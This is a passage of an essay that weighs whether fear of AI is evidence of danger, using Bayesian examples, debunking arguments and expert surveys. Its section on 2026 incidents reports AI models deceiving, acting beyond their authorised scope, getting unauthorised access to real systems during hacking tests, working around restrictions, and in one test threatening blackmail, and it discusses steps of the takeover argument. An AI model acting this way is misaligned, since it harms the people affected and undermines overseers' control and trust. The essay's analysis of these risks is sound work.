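Suppose a person's other evidence puts the chance that a new technology is dangerous at 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 technologies like it, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. If fear arises in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 60 per cent of safe ones, people will fear 45 dangerous technologies and 570 safe ones. Of these 615 frightening technologies, 45 are dangerous, or about 7.3 per cent. As a formula:

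P(danger given fear) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.073

The fear is therefore weak evidence of danger. The result changes if fear is a worse guide.

| Share of dangerous cases that cause fear | Share of safe cases that cause fear | Chance of danger, given fear |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 60% | 90% | 3.4% |

When fear is equally common in dangerous and safe cases, feeling it isn't evidence either way, and the probability of danger stays at 5 per cent. If a critic proves that fear of AI is like this, someone who had let the feeling raise their estimate to 7.3 per cent should go back to 5, but no lower, because the other evidence hasn't changed.

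Fear would be evidence of safety only if safe things frightened people more often than dangerous ones. Jong and Visala's *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* draws a similar distinction between causes of belief that are unconnected to the truth and causes that tend to produce false beliefs. Fear does sometimes mislead, as when people dread nuclear power but are relaxed about X-rays. But critics would need to show that fear generally misleads in this way about technologies like AI, and the usual evolutionary explanation doesn't imply that it does.

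Suppose Maria and Tom both worry about AI. Maria knows nothing about how it works and fears it by instinct. If the critics are right, she should set her fear aside, but she can't conclude that AI is safe. She could ask what AI researchers think, and might learn that their median estimate of existential risk is 5 per cent, which may be more than she expected. Tom puts the risk at 5 per cent because he finds the argument from instrumental convergence fairly convincing. He also feels uneasy about clever machines, but he hasn't counted the unease as evidence, so explaining where it comes from gives him no reason to lower his estimate. To change his mind, a critic has to find a fault in the argument.

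Many people are probably somewhere between Maria and Tom. Suppose Tom had said 10 per cent, and then learned that fear had doubled his odds. Halving them to correct for this would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 18, a probability of about 5.3 per cent. Debunking could reduce an estimate by a definite amount in this way, but nobody has measured how much fear changes people's estimates of AI risk. Even the lower figure might justify precautions, if missing a real danger would do much more harm than a false alarm.

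Likewise, a developer who feels equally calm about dangerous and safe systems can't use that calm as evidence that a system is safe.

### When fear chooses the arguments

A critic can reply that Tom's argument does depend on fear, because frightened people are more likely to find alarming arguments, accept them and pass them on. Suppose there are 100 equally good arguments about AI risk, 50 alarming and 50 reassuring. If people repeat 80 per cent of the alarming ones and 40 per cent of the reassuring ones, a newcomer will hear 40 alarming arguments and 20 reassuring ones. The newcomer could check all 60, find no mistakes, and still wrongly believe that the case for danger is twice as strong as the case against it. Lewis's advice to work through the sum wouldn't correct this belief, because the newcomer hasn't heard the other 40 arguments.

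Fear could also affect who joins a field. Kahane describes an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give people whatever pleasant experiences they wanted. Most philosophers agree that this thought experiment is a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become professional philosophers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, students who find the case for AI risk unconvincing probably seldom become AI safety researchers, and students who are terrified by it may refuse to build AI. Agreement within either profession is therefore weaker evidence than if people had joined at random.

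More discussion among the same people might not correct a bias caused by fear. Street considers the objection that rational reflection can correct evolution's influence on our values. She answers that people can judge a value only by relying on other values, which evolution has also influenced. Similarly, if fear had shaped a whole field's assumptions, favourite examples and sense of which objections are silly, the field's members could argue for years without noticing fear's influence.

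But Street is writing about values, and she thinks people have no independent standard to check those against. AI researchers can run a model and see what it does, and their fear doesn't determine the result. Fear may still influence which tests they run and which results they publish. They could limit this influence by announcing tests in advance and publishing every result. Funders could also pay capable people to develop whichever side of the argument had received less attention.

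### Has concern followed the evidence?

Another of Kahane's examples suggests testing whether someone would reach the same conclusion from the opposite evidence. A doting mother thinks her son's behaviour is admirable, and would think so even if he had done the opposite. Someone who treats an AI's disobedience as proof of danger, and its obedience as proof that it is hiding something, reasons the same way. So does someone who dismisses disobedience as an ordinary bug and takes obedience as proof of safety.

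Concern about AI has a mixed record on this test. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but the median estimate of existential risk stayed the same. This is surprising, although faster progress might not make AI more dangerous, and people's preference for round numbers might explain some of the lack of change. The American public did feel more threatened after ChatGPT appeared.

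Some people have changed their minds about the risks of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky began without any anxiety about AI and became worried after studying it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spent decades helping to create the technology and says he "now" takes existential risk seriously. Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain his concern. Hanson might answer that recent advances set off an old fear, but a fear set off by advances in AI is at least partly a response to evidence.

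### What the incidents of 2026 add

Tests of AI systems in 2026 produced evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting its actions. Fear might have influenced the decision to shelve Astra, but it can't easily explain why Astra scored worse than its predecessor.

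In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude working around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than earlier incidents. In those, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

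In those earlier break-ins, the models could have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. However, when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

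Misbehaviour was much more common in another set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These results are a poor guide to everyday use because the testers had asked the model to hack and had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

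People's worries can still affect how many incidents they discover, because they have to look for them. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring about how often such incidents had happened, though the search relied partly on Claude to review Claude's own actions.

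These incidents support one step in the argument for AI takeover, the claim that capable systems may exceed the limits people set. They offer much less support for other steps, such as the claims that an AI would resist correction for long or could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Anthropic says that in the four break-ins Claude kept trying to solve its assigned exercise, though in some cases it tried to stop the task, and that it never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence. Claude's focus on the exercise offers limited reassurance, because Stuart Russell's coffee robot also has no goal beyond finishing its task. The lack of concealment is more reassuring, though Astra's deception is a reason not to assume that every model will be as open.

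The incidents raise the probability of takeover only if they were more likely in a world where takeover is coming. Suppose a person starts with a 5 per cent chance that people will eventually lose control of AI. If incidents like these had a 95 per cent chance in that case and 50 per cent otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 9 per cent. If one loss of control in ten would lead to extinction, and the incidents don't change that proportion, the estimate for extinction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. A sceptic who thinks early AI agents were bound to misbehave in either case should not change their estimate. These figures are invented, but people who disagree about the incidents could usefully compare their own.

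Human fears may also have helped to cause some of the misbehaviour. In *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Gulf News reports on the test where Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has eliminated the behaviour from newer models, according to the article. If Anthropic is right about the source, the blackmail is weak evidence that capable systems naturally seek to survive, and different training data might prevent it. But a threat that a model learned from frightened people is still a real threat, and nobody has shown that the break-ins of 2026 had the same source.

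### Is the disagreement just self-interest?

Andrew Ng suspects that people who warn about AI often gain from doing so, and Yampolskiy suspects the same of people who offer reassurance. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in a talk on why experts disagree about superintelligence, calls such explanations "too glib". He points out that many worried people have given up the chance of a fortune in AI development for safety work that is merely well paid. He adds that sceptics may want money and power, but have a far greater interest in staying alive.

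Both points are better evidence of sincerity than of sound judgement. People make sacrifices for mistaken causes, and smokers risk their lives despite their interest in staying alive. Nielsen himself describes how self-interest can influence an honest person's beliefs. Betting on AI brings wealth and status, mass death is unpleasant to think about, and AI's early benefits will make people who worry seem wrong for some time. This comes close to Bulverism, but he first argues that the danger is real. He also criticises his own side for alarmism, overconfidence and mistaking plausible stories for facts.

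Nielsen thinks informed people disagree about AI risk mainly because they start from different assumptions and demand different amounts of proof. Some want direct evidence of catastrophe, while others, including him, find rough models and scenarios convincing enough to warrant deep concern. He adds that many people reject the risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. In his view, the more basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it. In the 1990s, the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to bring about the apocalypse. Their attacks killed dozens of people, but they lacked the competence to achieve their aim, and Nielsen fears that AI could supply that competence.

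The AI in this scenario may be perfectly obedient, so discrediting the fear of powerful machines would not weaken Nielsen's argument. Clint might attribute the argument to fear of formidable human strangers instead, but Aum Shinrikyo really was dangerous. A better objection is that governments could keep dangerous materials from such people and use AI to help defend against them. Nielsen considers this the best reply, but doubts that institutions would adapt quickly enough.

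Nielsen compares the dispute to an early one about climate change. In the early twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human activity would warm the planet, because they believed different simple models. Nobody could have learned who was right by studying either man's temperament. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and further work and observation led to today's consensus by the 1990s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and may be harder to improve, since nobody can reliably predict what a mind far more capable than ours would do.
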